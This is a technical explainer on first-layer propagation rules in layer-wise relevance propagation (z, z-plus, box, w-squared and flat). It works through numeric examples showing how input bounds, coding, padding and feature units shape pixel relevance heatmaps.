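# First-layer rules in layer-wise relevance propagation: the box, w-squared and flat rules

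## What a first-layer rule does in layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single output of a trained neural network. If an image classifier labels a photograph "rooster", LRP computes how much each pixel contributed to the "rooster" score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, and researchers have since applied it to text and scientific data. LRP requires no retraining and uses only the network's weights and the values its neurons took while processing the input.

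These networks are stacks of layers. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. A neuron is called "off" when its output is zero.

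LRP runs through these layers in reverse. It gives the output neuron a relevance equal to its score, divides that relevance among the neurons that feed it, and repeats the division layer by layer down to the pixels. A neuron that feeds several neurons above it receives a share from each. Colour images have three input values per pixel, so Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, add the three relevances for each pixel and draw the sums as a heatmap. They compare the process to an electrical circuit, in which current splits at every junction without loss, so the currents at the far ends add up to the current that went in.

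The corresponding property for relevance is conservation, which means that the total is the same in every layer and the pixels of the heatmap sum to the score. In practice conservation is often approximate, because the bias contributes to a neuron's sum but is not an input that could receive a share of the relevance. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes relevance as conserved except for the part that biases and numerical stabilisers absorb.

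*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) treats each bias as an extra input node with its own relevance. When biases are counted this way, the relevance totals on the image classifier VGG-16 agree to within rounding error.

A heatmap can satisfy conservation without showing which pixels matter. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give two deliberately useless examples. One spreads the score evenly over the whole image, and the other puts all of it on the first pixel. Both sum to the right total and contain no negative values. The content of an explanation therefore depends on the propagation rule, which is the formula for dividing each neuron's relevance.

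Most rules, including all those compared below, have a common form:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, $R_i$ is the relevance of neuron or pixel i in the layer below, and i' runs over all the inputs of neuron j. A rule is defined by its choice of $q_{ij}$, the unnormalized share of neuron j's relevance that goes to input i. Dividing by the sum of these shares turns them into fractions that add up to one, so the form conserves relevance for any q whose sum is not zero. Multiplying all the shares for a neuron by the same nonzero constant leaves the fractions unchanged.

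The first-layer rule is the last step of the backward pass, where i stands for a pixel or another raw input. By then, the layers above have determined how much relevance each first-layer neuron has. The first-layer rule only distributes that relevance among the inputs connected to the neuron. In the procedure that Montavon and colleagues propose for large networks, every layer except the first uses the same rule.

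### The z-rule and a neuron with three pixels

In the forward pass, input i adds the product of its value and its weight to the sum of neuron j. Bach and colleagues distribute the neuron's relevance in proportion to these products, setting $q_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. This is the z-rule, which later papers also call LRP-0. An input whose product has the opposite sign to the sum receives relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's.

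An example with one neuron and three pixels shows where this goes wrong. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the picture is x = (0, 0.5, 1). The weights are w = (−2, 1, 1) and there is no bias. The products of weights and pixel values are 0, 0.5 and 1, and their sum is 1.5, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If this neuron is the whole network, its relevance is also 1.5, and the z-rule gives the pixels relevances of (0, 0.5, 1).

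The black pixel gets no relevance, yet the neuron fires only because that pixel is dark. If the pixel were white, the sum would be −0.5 and the neuron would be off. The neuron turns off once the pixel's value reaches 0.75. It responds to a dark pixel beside brighter ones, but the heatmap shows only the brighter ones. Real tasks contain the same kind of evidence. Bach and colleagues point out that a handwritten "1" is recognisable partly because it lacks the horizontal bar at the top that would make it a "7".

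This happens because zero times any weight is zero. The result therefore also depends on how the image is coded. Suppose a preprocessing step subtracts 0.5 from every pixel, so that the same picture becomes (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The three weights sum to zero, so the neuron still outputs 1.5 and needs no new bias. The products are now 1, 0 and 0.5. The black pixel receives the largest share, and the grey pixel, which had a third of the relevance before, receives none. The relevance has changed because zero now stands for grey instead of black, although the picture and the neuron's behaviour are the same.

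Shifts like this are routine. Bach and colleagues normalised handwritten digits to an average of zero before training one of their networks, and Montavon and colleagues coded theirs from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. The difficulty also arises with rules other than the z-rule. In Gibaru and Nyiri's theory, an input of zero has no active connection to the layer above, so it gets zero relevance under every rule the theory covers.

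### Why hidden layers have an easier time

After a ReLU, values are never negative. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe an active neuron as encoding a feature that is present in the image, such as the comb of the rooster. Zero then naturally means that the feature is absent, and it seems reasonable to give it no relevance. But the absence of a feature can also cause a hidden neuron to fire, and the z-rule still gives that feature no relevance, just as it gives none to a black pixel. Even so, the network itself determines what zero means in a hidden layer, whereas the meaning of a zero input depends on a convention chosen by whoever prepared the data.

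Input values that are never negative also allow a more stable rule, the z-plus rule, which keeps only the positive weights. It uses $q_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}^+$, where $w_{ij}^+$ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. No claim can then be negative, so no share of a positive relevance can be negative either. For the three pixels in their original coding, the z-plus rule gives (0, 0.5, 1) again, so the black pixel still receives no relevance.

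With signed inputs, the z-plus rule can fail. In the shifted coding, the picture (−0.5, −0.25, 0.25) gives the neuron a sum of 1 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, so it is on. The claims under the z-plus rule are 0, −0.25 and 0.25, which add up to zero, so the rule divides by zero. Some authors, including Gibaru and Nyiri, take the positive part of the product rather than of the weight. The two definitions agree when inputs are non-negative. For this picture, the alternative gives claims of 1, 0 and 0.25, which avoids the division by zero but still depends on the coding.

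A related problem with the z-rule is cancellation in the denominator. Suppose the first pixel in the original coding rises from 0 to 0.7. The products become −1.4, 0.5 and 1, which sum to only 0.1. Divided by that sum, they are −14, 5 and 10, and the pixels would receive these values if the layers above gave the neuron a relevance of 1. If the neuron's relevance is instead its own output of 0.1, the pixels receive −1.4, 0.5 and 1, and the first of these is still fourteen times the neuron's relevance in magnitude. Bach and colleagues note that these values have no upper limit as the sum approaches zero, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, also lists the z-rule as numerically unstable near zero. Negative weights are enough to cause cancellation. Signed inputs are a second source of it, and when they are present, dropping the negative weights no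 longer prevents it.

The standard repair is to add a small constant, epsilon, that moves the denominator away from zero. In the last example, an epsilon of 0.1 doubles the denominator from 0.1 to 0.2. That halves the fractions to −7, 2.5 and 5, which now sum to one half, so half of the relevance is lost. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses the same epsilon in every layer of a network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, and reports a smoother redistribution. Scores computed with epsilon still resemble the product of each input and the gradient of the output, and they still measure every input from an implicit reference of zero.

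### Root points and search directions

Montavon and colleagues make the reference explicit in deep Taylor decomposition, which compares the actual input with a root point, an input at which the neuron's output just reaches zero. A ReLU neuron is linear between these two points, so its output is the sum, over its inputs, of the weight times the difference between the input's actual value and its value at the root point. Each term is the relevance of one input, so an input with the same value at both points gets none.

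A neuron generally has many root points. In the example, they form the plane −2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0. One way to pick a single root point is to start at the actual input and move in a fixed direction until the neuron's output reaches zero. The supplement to the paper uses this idea to derive a general formula for a neuron whose relevance equals its output, $R_j = \max(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j)$, where $b_j$ is the bias.

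Write the root point as $\tilde{x}_i = x_i + t v_i$, where v is the search direction and t is the distance to travel along it. At the root the weighted sum plus the bias must equal zero:

$$\sum_i (x_i + t v_i)\, w_{ij} + b_j = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = -\frac{R_j}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}}$$

The distance between the actual value and the root value of input i is $x_i - \tilde{x}_i = -t v_i$. Multiplying it by the weight gives the relevance that passes from neuron j to input i:

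$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = w_{ij}(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

This is the common form with $q_{ij} = v_i w_{ij}$. It also covers inactive neurons, which have no relevance to pass on. The shares don't depend on the bias, which affects only how far away the root lies. The length of $v$ cancels, so the shares depend on $v$ only through its direction, which may differ from one neuron to the next.

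For the z-rule, the search direction is the input itself, v = x, so the search follows the straight line from the input towards the point where all inputs are zero. In the original coding, that point is an all-black picture. The first pixel is black at both ends of the line, so it receives no relevance. In the shifted coding, that point is a uniform grey picture, and the first pixel changes from black to grey along the line. Both pictures are valid roots because this neuron is off for any uniform image.

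Other directions produce very different heatmaps. With v = (1, 0, 0), only the first pixel changes, from 0 to 0.75, and it receives the entire relevance of 1.5. That heatmap also conserves relevance, as (0, 0.5, 1) does.

Montavon and colleagues restrict this freedom by requiring the search to stay among admissible inputs and reach a root there. Their proofs assume that biases are zero or negative. For pixels with a known range, the box rule searches towards the image in which each pixel takes whichever extreme value activates the neuron least. For inputs without limits, the w-squared rule takes the shortest path to a root. In the table, $l_i$ and $h_i$ are the lowest and highest values input i can take, and $w_{ij}^-$ is the negative part of the weight, which is zero for a positive weight.

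| Rule | Search direction $v_i$ | $q_{ij}$ | Input domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | $x_i$ | $x_i w_{ij}$ | any domain that contains the line to zero |
| z-plus | $x_i$ if $w_{ij} > 0$, otherwise 0 | $x_i w_{ij}^+$ | values of zero or more |
| box | $x_i - l_i$ if $w_{ij} > 0$, $x_i - h_i$ if $w_{ij} < 0$ | $x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$ | values from $l_i \le 0$ to $h_i \ge 0$ |
| w-squared | $w_{ij}$ | $w_{ij}^2$ | all real numbers |
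| flat | none | 1 | no assumption |

The flat rule has no direction given because its originators did not derive it from one. Samek and colleagues list it as a way to lower a heatmap's resolution and mark it as outside deep Taylor decomposition.

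## Setting up the box rule for pixels

Every pixel has a lowest and a highest possible value, and the box rule uses both. Together, these ranges form a box in which every valid image is a point. The box is a cube for three pixels and has about 150,000 dimensions for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

Montavon and colleagues derive the rule from their general formula for search directions, which requires only a direction that stays inside the box and leads to a root point. The root nearest to the image can lie outside the box, and finding the nearest root inside the box is difficult in general, so they search along a single segment, where finding the root takes one division.

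### From the image to a corner of the box

The segment runs from the image to the corner of the box where the neuron's sum is lowest. At this corner, pixels with positive weights take their lowest value $l_i$, since lowering them reduces the sum, and pixels with negative weights take their highest value $h_i$, since raising them reduces it.

If zero lies between the bounds, every product of weight and corner value is zero or negative, so a neuron with a zero or negative bias is off at the corner. The neuron is on at the image, so it must switch off somewhere along the segment. The whole segment lies inside the box because the box is convex.

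The search direction is the difference between the image and the corner. Multiplying it by the weights gives the unnormalised shares:

$$q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\,w_{ij}^-$$

A weight is either positive or negative, so at least one of the two terms is zero. Multiplying out the brackets gives the box rule's entry in the earlier table of rules.

Take the neuron with weights (−2, 1, 1) and the picture (0, 0.5, 1), with bounds of 0 for black and 1 for white. The corner is (1, 0, 0), a white pixel beside two black ones, and the neuron's sum there is −2. The shares are:

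- first pixel: (0 − 1) × (−2) = 2
- second pixel: (0.5 − 0) × 1 = 0.5
- third pixel: (1 − 0) × 1 = 1

They add up to 3.5, so the neuron's relevance of 1.5 splits into (0.857, 0.214, 0.429). The black pixel, which got no relevance under the z-rule, gets the most under the box rule. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025), a study of networks that decode error-correcting codes, calls the inability to credit zero-valued inputs "an obvious sign of bias". Under the box rule, a pixel gets zero relevance from a neuron only if its weight is zero or it has the value that activates that neuron least.

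The total of 3.5 is also the drop in the neuron's sum between the image (1.5) and the corner (−2). The root lies where the sum has fallen by 1.5, three sevenths of the way from the image to the corner, at (0.429, 0.286, 0.571). It is 0.64 away from the image, and the nearest root overall is 0.61 away, so in this case the restricted search finds a root that is almost as close.

### Why the shares are never negative

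When a pixel is within its bounds, $x_i - l_i$ is nonnegative and multiplies a nonnegative weight, while $x_i - h_i$ is nonpositive and multiplies a nonpositive weight. Both products are therefore nonnegative, and so is $q_{ij}$. Each pixel's fraction of the neuron's relevance then lies between zero and one.

This removes the cancellation that made the z-rule unstable. For the picture whose first pixel is 0.7, the z-rule turned a relevance of 1 into −14, 5 and 10. The box rule has shares of 0.6, 0.5 and 1 for the same picture, so it gives the pixels relevances of 0.286, 0.238 and 0.476.

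The shares are all zero only if every pixel with a nonzero weight has its corner value. If the same condition on its bias holds, the neuron is then off and has no relevance to pass on. A program still has to avoid dividing zero by zero, so Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016), a guide to programming LRP, adds one billionth to the denominator.

Because the box rule keeps the shares positive, it can hide the fact that a pixel lowers the neuron's sum. In the picture with the 0.7 pixel, that pixel lowers the sum by 1.4 but receives a positive 0.286, because a white pixel would have lowered the sum by 2. The rule assigns relevance according to the distance between a pixel's value and the worst possible one, so this step does not show which pixels are evidence against a feature. Negative values can still appear in the heatmap, but only where the layers above have already given a first-layer neuron negative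 relevance.

### Each neuron has its own reference

Each neuron's corner depends on the signs of its weights. Suppose the network has a second neuron with weights (1, −1, 1), and the network's output is the sum of the two neurons. For the picture (0, 0.5, 1), the second neuron's sum is 0.5 and its corner is (0, 1, 0). Its shares are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the pixels receive (0, 0.167, 0.333).

The box rule compares the black pixel with white for the first neuron and with black for the second, so the heatmap has no single reference image. The pixel gets 0.857 from the first neuron and nothing from the second. Adding both neurons' contributions gives the heatmap (0.857, 0.381, 0.762), which sums to the network's output of 2.

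Real networks combine far more references for each pixel. The image classifier VGG-11 has 64 filters in its first layer, each with a three-by-three-pixel window and a stride of one. A pixel away from the border lies in nine windows, so it receives relevance from up to 576 neurons. The reference also varies by colour channel. If a filter has a positive weight for red and negative weights for green and blue at some position, the reference there is cyan, with no red and full green and blue.

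### Computing the bounds after preprocessing

The bounds must be in the coding that the network receives. Most classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, expect intensities from 0 to 1 from which a preprocessing step has subtracted a mean and which it has then divided by a standard deviation. Each colour channel has its own constants. The same two operations turn 0 and 1 into the bounds:

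$$l = \frac{0 - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}, \qquad h = \frac{1 - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | −2.118 | 2.249 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | −2.036 | 2.429 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | −1.804 | 2.640 |

Computing these bounds in code is safer than typing them in by hand. The tutorial *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* for Zennit, a software library that implements LRP, passes one pixel of zeros and one pixel of ones through the same normalisation function as the photographs. The bounds then update automatically if someone changes the normalisation constants.

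If a pixel's original intensity is p, its normalised value lies p/std above the lower bound and (1 − p)/std below the upper bound, so the mean cancels out. A red intensity of 0.2, for example, normalises to −1.245, which is 0.873 above the lower bound and 3.493 below the upper one. A neuron with a positive weight for this pixel multiplies that weight by 0.873. A neuron with a negative weight responds to darkness and multiplies the weight's magnitude by 3.493, so a dark pixel counts for more with it.

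For the same reason, the box rule doesn't depend on the coding as the z-rule does. In the shifted coding of the running example, the bounds become −0.5 and 0.5, and the shares are again 2, 0.5 and 1. Changing the scale has no effect either, if the network's weights change to compensate.

For MNIST handwritten digits, Montavon codes black as −1 and white as 1, and uses these values as bounds. Zero is then a medium grey, whereas it is a dark grey in the coding from −0.5 to 1.5 that Montavon and colleagues chose. The box rule measures distances from black and white in both cases, so it doesn't matter which shade zero represents.

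### The algorithm

For a fully connected layer, the rule needs the weight matrix W and two copies of it. W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ keeps the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Each matrix has one row per pixel and one column per neuron. X, L and H are lists of the pixel values, lower bounds and upper bounds, and R holds the relevance of the first-layer neurons. Montavon and colleagues compute the result in three steps, in which ⊘ and ⊙ mean dividing and multiplying entry by entry:

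$$Z = W^\top X - (W^+)^\top L - (W^-)^\top H$$

$$N = R \oslash Z$$

$$R_{\text{pixels}} = X \odot (W N) - L \odot (W^+ N) - H \odot (W^- N)$$

The first step computes every neuron's denominator, the second divides each neuron's relevance by it, and the third sends the results back to the pixels. In the example with one neuron, Z is 1.5 − 0 + 2 = 3.5 and N is 1.5/3.5 = 0.429. The term with X contributes (0, 0.214, 0.429), which matches the z-rule except for the denominator. The term with L is zero because black is coded as zero. The term with H gives the first pixel, which is black, its relevance of 0.857. W⁺ and W⁻ are the same for every image, so a program can compute them once and reuse them.

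Writing out these matrices for a convolutional layer would be wasteful, since the layer applies the same few weights at every position. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, gives a version that uses only operations found in every deep learning library:

1. Run the image through the first layer, an image filled with the lower bounds through a copy with only positive parameters, and an image filled with the upper bounds through a copy with only negative parameters. Subtract the second and third results from the first to get z.
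2. Divide the relevance of each first-layer neuron by its entry in z, and call the result s.
3. Multiply z by s entry by entry, add everything up, and let the library compute the gradient of this number with respect to the image and the two bound images, treating s as a constant.
4. Multiply each gradient by the image it belongs to and add the three products.

The last step has plus signs where the matrix version has minus signs. The subtraction in the first step already negates the gradients for the two bound images, so subtracting again would undo the negation.

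The layer adds its bias to the first of the three results. If the two copies hold the positive and negative parts of the bias, the subtraction removes it, and the pixels receive all of the relevance. If the copies have no bias, the layer's bias stays in the denominator and conservation fails. For ImageNet networks, Montavon and colleagues deliberately kept positive biases in the denominator, which lets these biases absorb part of the relevance as if they were extra neurons.

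### What the bounds do to the shares

Bounds express an assumption about what a pixel could have been, and changing them changes the heatmap even though the network and the image stay the same. If both bounds are zero, each share is just the pixel's value times its weight, and the rule becomes the z-rule. If the bounds are −B and B, the formula simplifies:

$$q_{ij} = x_i w_{ij} + B\,|w_{ij}|$$

As B grows, the second term swamps the first, and the shares approach the absolute sizes of the weights. The running example shows the progression:

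| Bounds | Shares $q$ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 2, 0.5, 1 | 0.857, 0.214, 0.429 |
| −1 and 1 | 2, 1.5, 2 | 0.545, 0.409, 0.545 |
| −10 and 10 | 20, 10.5, 11 | 0.723, 0.380, 0.398 |
| limit of wide bounds | proportional to 2, 1, 1 | 0.750, 0.375, 0.375 |

With bounds of −10 and 10, the grey pixel and the white pixel receive nearly the same relevance, because their weights are equal and their values hardly affect the result. The picture still determines how much relevance each neuron has, but the division of that relevance among the pixels in the neuron's window depends almost entirely on the weights. Montavon and colleagues mention older measures of variable importance that also use absolute weights, and using very wide bounds amounts to applying such a measure to each neuron separately.

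Widening the box on only one side, with bounds of 0 and 10, gives shares of 20, 0.5 and 1, so the black pixel takes 1.395 of the 1.5 available. A high upper bound inflates the share of every pixel with a negative weight, because the pixel is then far darker than the brightest value the bounds allow. Similarly, a very low lower bound inflates the shares of pixels with positive weights.

The normalised ImageNet bounds are already fairly wide in this sense. A pixel of exactly average colour is zero in every channel, so it would receive no relevance under the z-rule. Under the box rule, its red channel contributes 2.118 times a positive weight or 2.249 times the size of a negative one. Both multiples are roughly half of the largest possible, 4.367.

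### Theoretical limits or the extremes of a dataset

The bounds could be the limits of the image format or the lowest and highest values in a dataset. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* defines them as the lowest and highest possible pixel values, which means the limits of the format. The choice rarely matters for ordinary photographs, since almost any large collection contains some fully black and some fully white pixels.

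The choice of upper bound matters when the file format allows much higher values than the data can contain. Suppose a camera records 12-bit values and the software stores them in 16-bit files, which can hold values 16 times the camera's maximum. If the camera's maximum is scaled to 1, setting the upper bound to 16 raises the black pixel's fraction in the running example from 57% to 96%. The camera's maximum is the sensible upper bound here, because the camera can't record anything brighter.

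Taking the bounds from a dataset's extremes causes problems, especially if each pixel position gets separate bounds. For example, a position near the edge may be black in every training image. Its lowest and highest values are then equal, so both distances in the formula are zero and a black pixel there can never receive relevance, even if the network depends on it being black. A bright pixel at that position in a new image lies outside the bounds, and its share can turn negative. Calculating one pair of bounds for each colour channel, using all its positions, avoids most of these problems.

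Taking the bounds from each image separately would be even worse, because it hides differences in contrast and makes heatmaps of different images hard to compare. With bounds of 0 and 1, a faint version of the example picture, (0.4, 0.5, 0.6), has shares of 1.2, 0.5 and 0.6, or 52%, 22% and 26% of the total. With its own extremes of 0.4 and 0.6 as bounds, the percentages become 57%, 14% and 29%, the same as for the original picture.

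### Padding at the border

Many convolutional networks surround the image with a border of zeros so that windows can extend past its edge. The first layer of VGG-11 adds a border one pixel wide, so at a corner only four of the nine positions in a window are real pixels. The padding positions are zero for every image, and after normalisation zero represents the average colour.

Padding pixels are always zero, so their lower and upper bounds should both be zero too. The convolutional algorithm ensures this automatically if the bound images are the same size as the photograph, as they are in Montavon's code. The layer then pads the photograph and both bound images with zeros, so all the relevance goes to the real pixels.

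Padding the images by hand before filling in the bounds is a mistake, because the padding then gets the bounds meant for real pixels and can receive relevance. Suppose the first pixel of the running example is padding with a value of zero. If both of its bounds are zero, it receives no relevance, and the two real pixels receive 0.5 and 1. If its bounds are 0 and 1, it receives 0.857, and cropping the heatmap to the size of the photograph discards 57% of the neuron's relevance.

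Padding can cause problems even when the bounds are correct. For images larger than those a network was built for, running the whole image through the network at once is faster than moving the network across it and combining the heatmaps. But Montavon and colleagues warn that border padding can make the faster method unreliable, and they recommend the slower one when in doubt.

### When the first layer does not see pixels

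In some networks a more complicated transformation comes before the first layer, and the bounds have to pass through it too. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*, work with networks that represent data in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits tree-like hierarchies. One of their networks classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. It normalises each pixel, multiplies the result by 0.25, and applies an exponential map, which carries points from flat space into the curved one:

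$$s = \frac{\sinh \lVert v \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\, v$$

Here v is the vector of one pixel's three scaled colour values, and ‖v‖ is its length. Xiong and colleagues apply all of these steps to the intensity range from 0 to 1 and use the resulting box for every image.

With the paper's constants, normalisation gives the red channel a range of −1.989 to 2.059, and scaling reduces this to −0.497 to 0.515. The exponential map then stretches each pixel by a factor that depends on all three colours, so transforming only a black and a white pixel does not give the right bounds. White gives the highest red coordinate, about 0.589, but cyan gives a lower one (−0.567) than black (−0.555) because its strong green and blue values increase the stretching. The lower bound must be −0.567, or some valid pixels would fall outside the box. The box also contains combinations that no pixel can produce, since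 the transformed colours fill a curved region. This does not affect positivity, which requires only that every actual value lies within its bounds.

The curved space gives each window an additional input, the "time coordinate", which is the square root of one plus the sum of the squared values in the window. Xiong and colleagues compute its bounds from those of the colour coordinates. For a window of three by three pixels with three channels, it lies between 1 and about 3.28. The lower bound of 1 violates the condition that zero lies between the bounds. The shares stay non-negative, but a positive weight on the time coordinate could keep a neuron on even at its corner, in which case the segment contains no root point.

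The time coordinate is not part of the photograph, so its relevance must go to the pixels. Xiong and colleagues divide it in proportion to the squared colour coordinates in the window. This brings back a reference at zero for that part of the relevance, since a pixel of average colour has coordinates of zero and gets none of it. If every colour coordinate in the window is zero, they record this relevance as unassigned.

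They tested the explanations on 512 images by replacing pixels with the average colour and measuring how much the predicted probability fell, averaged over different numbers of pixels. When they kept only the highest-ranked pixels, where a smaller drop is better, the average drop was 0.277 for their preferred version of LRP, 0.505 for an alternative version and 0.663 for a random ranking. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels, where a larger drop is better, the drop was 0.637 for their preferred version, slightly below the 0.664 for the random ranking. Both versions of LRP used the same box and differed only in how they passed relevance through the curved-space maps, so these numbers do not measure the box rule's contribution.

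## Using the w-squared rule for unbounded features and embeddings

Many inputs, such as ground movements, temperature anomalies and the coordinates of word vectors, can be positive or negative and have no fixed minimum or maximum. Any bounds for the box rule would be a guess, and a wrong guess distorts the heatmap. The w-squared rule needs no bounds because it divides each neuron's relevance among the inputs in proportion to the squared weights.

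### The shortest path to a root

If every real number is a valid input, the search for a root point can go anywhere. Montavon and colleagues then choose the root nearest to the actual input in straight-line distance. For a step of a given length, the neuron's sum falls most when the step runs directly against the weight vector, so the nearest root lies on the line through the input along that vector. The search direction is therefore v = w, and the general formula for search directions gives:

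$$q_{ij} = w_{ij}^2, \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j$$

The input's value has dropped out, because it affects only how far away the root is.

In the running example, the weights (−2, 1, 1) have squares of 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6, so the neuron's relevance of 1.5 splits into (1.0, 0.25, 0.25). The root is (0.5, 0.25, 0.75), at a distance of 0.61 from the picture (0, 0.5, 1). The black pixel gets the most relevance, as it did under the box rule, but now only because its weight is the largest in magnitude. The grey and white pixels get equal relevance because their weights are equal.

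This root happens to be a valid picture, but the nearest root for the picture (0, 0, 1) is not. The neuron's sum there is 1, and the nearest root is (0.333, −0.167, 0.833), where the second pixel is darker than black. The w-squared rule gives that pixel a share of 0.167, although no valid change to it could lower the neuron's sum. The box rule gives it nothing. Montavon and colleagues accordingly list the w-squared rule as unsuitable for inputs that have bounds or cannot be negative. On handwritten digits, its heatmaps followed the strokes less closely than the box rule's. The shares it assigns to such inputs are still never negative and always add up to one, but the root that justifies them may not be a possible input.

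The w-squared rule also works for neurons with positive biases, because an unbounded line along a neuron's weight vector always crosses the plane of root points. The only exception is a neuron whose weights are all zero. If its bias is positive, the neuron is always active, no root exists, and the formula divides zero by zero.

The w-squared rule takes less code than the box rule. With one row per input and one column per neuron in the weight matrix W, the program squares every entry, divides each column by its total, and multiplies the result by the vector of first-layer relevances. The normalised matrix doesn't depend on the input values, so the program can compute it once and reuse it for every heatmap. For a convolutional layer, the program computes the denominators by running an image of ones through a copy of the layer with squared weights and no bias. The image of ones, like the bound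 images of the box rule, should be the same size as the original input so that no relevance goes to the padding.

### How the explanation still depends on the input

Because the w-squared rule uses only weights, each first-layer neuron has a fixed pattern of shares. The heatmap adds up these patterns in amounts that depend on the input, so it can vary from one input to another. If the network had only one first-layer neuron, the heatmap would show the same pattern for every input.

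The network from the discussion of the box rule has two neurons, with weights (−2, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). Under the w-squared rule, the first neuron always splits its relevance into fractions of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the second always splits its relevance equally among the three pixels. For the picture (0, 0.5, 1), their relevances are 1.5 and 0.5, so the heatmap is (1.167, 0.417, 0.417). For the picture (1, 0, 0.5), the first neuron is off and the second has a relevance of 1.5, so the heatmap is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

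Montavon and colleagues stress this point when they compare the rule with older measures of variable importance. Garson's 1991 measure, for example, uses the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. Such measures give a single ranking of a network's input variables. The w-squared rule gives an individual explanation for each example because it weights each neuron by a relevance that changes from one example to the next.

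For the running example, absolute weights would give (0.75, 0.375, 0.375), which is also the limit of the box rule for very wide bounds. The same derivation leads to absolute weights if "nearest" means that the largest change to any single input is as small as possible, because all inputs then change by the same amount. With straight-line distance, inputs with larger weights change more, so squared weights give them a larger share of the relevance than absolute weights do.

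The rule is also related to sensitivity analysis, which scores each input by the squared derivative of the network's output. For a single active neuron, the derivatives are the weights, so both methods rank the inputs identically. Montavon and colleagues describe sensitivity analysis as a Taylor expansion around a point very close to the input, in the direction that lowers the output fastest. The output at that point is almost unchanged, so almost none of it reaches the heatmap. The w-squared rule moves in the same kind of direction but continues to a root for each neuron, so it distributes all of that neuron's relevance.

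With several neurons, sensitivity analysis and the w-squared rule can give very different scores. In the two-neuron network with the picture (0, 0.5, 1), the output's derivatives are (−1, 0, 2), so sensitivity analysis gives scores in the ratio 1 to 0 to 4. The grey pixel scores zero because its weights of 1 and −1 cancel. The w-squared rule squares each weight before adding, so the grey pixel receives relevance from both neurons.

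### Units and standardisation

Suppose a landslide model has a neuron that adds vertical and horizontal ground movement, both in millimetres and both with a weight of 1. The w-squared rule divides the neuron's relevance equally between them. Converting the horizontal movement to centimetres turns a value of 30 into 3, so its weight must rise from 1 to 10 to keep the model's output the same. The squared weights are then 1 and 100, and horizontal movement gets 100/101 of the relevance, or about 99%.

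The meaning of "nearest" has changed, though the ground and the model's behaviour have not. Straight-line distance now treats a centimetre of horizontal movement as equal to a millimetre of vertical movement. The centimetre lowers the neuron's sum ten times as much as the millimetre, so the shortest path to a root is almost entirely horizontal.

The z-rule has the opposite weakness. Its relevance shares stay the same when a feature's units change, but not when a constant is added to the feature. An added constant doesn't affect the shares under the w-squared rule, because it changes only the bias.

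The usual remedy is to standardise each feature, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation before training. For this rule only the division matters. It also works on a network that is already trained, because dividing a feature by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ multiplies its weight by the same number:

$$q_{ij} = (w_{ij}\,\sigma_i)^2$$

If the standard deviation is 20 mm for vertical movement and 40 mm for horizontal movement, the squared values are 400 and 1,600, so the shares are 20% and 80%. Converting the horizontal movement to centimetres still gives (10 × 4)² = 1,600.

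When the features are uncorrelated, $(w_{ij}\sigma_i)^2$ is the part of the variance of the neuron's sum that comes from feature i, so the rule divides relevance according to how much each feature usually moves the sum. If a slope's horizontal movement is exactly average today and its vertical movement is extreme, horizontal movement still gets 80% of this neuron's relevance.

The same problem is clearer with rare events. A yes-or-no feature has a variance of 0.25 if it is true in half of all cases, but only 0.0099 if it is true in 1% of them. If a neuron gives both features the same weight before standardisation, the rare one gets only 3.8% of the relevance. Its share is the same even when it is true and the common feature is false, and those few cases are the ones a user might want explained.

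Standardising doesn't help with features that duplicate each other either. Suppose a neuron uses two identical copies of one measurement and one unrelated measurement with a weight of 1. All that matters for the output is that the weights of the copies add up to the right total, here also 1:

| Weights of the two copies | Squared weights of the copies, added up | Share of the copies together |
|---|---|---|
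| 1 and 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 5 and −4 | 41 | 98% |

All three neurons compute the same function. Real features are seldom exact copies, but readings from sensors placed close together and neighbouring points in a time series are nearly identical. Large weights of opposite sign can also arise when a neuron uses one input to cancel noise in another, and a broader objection to this family of rules is based on this effect.

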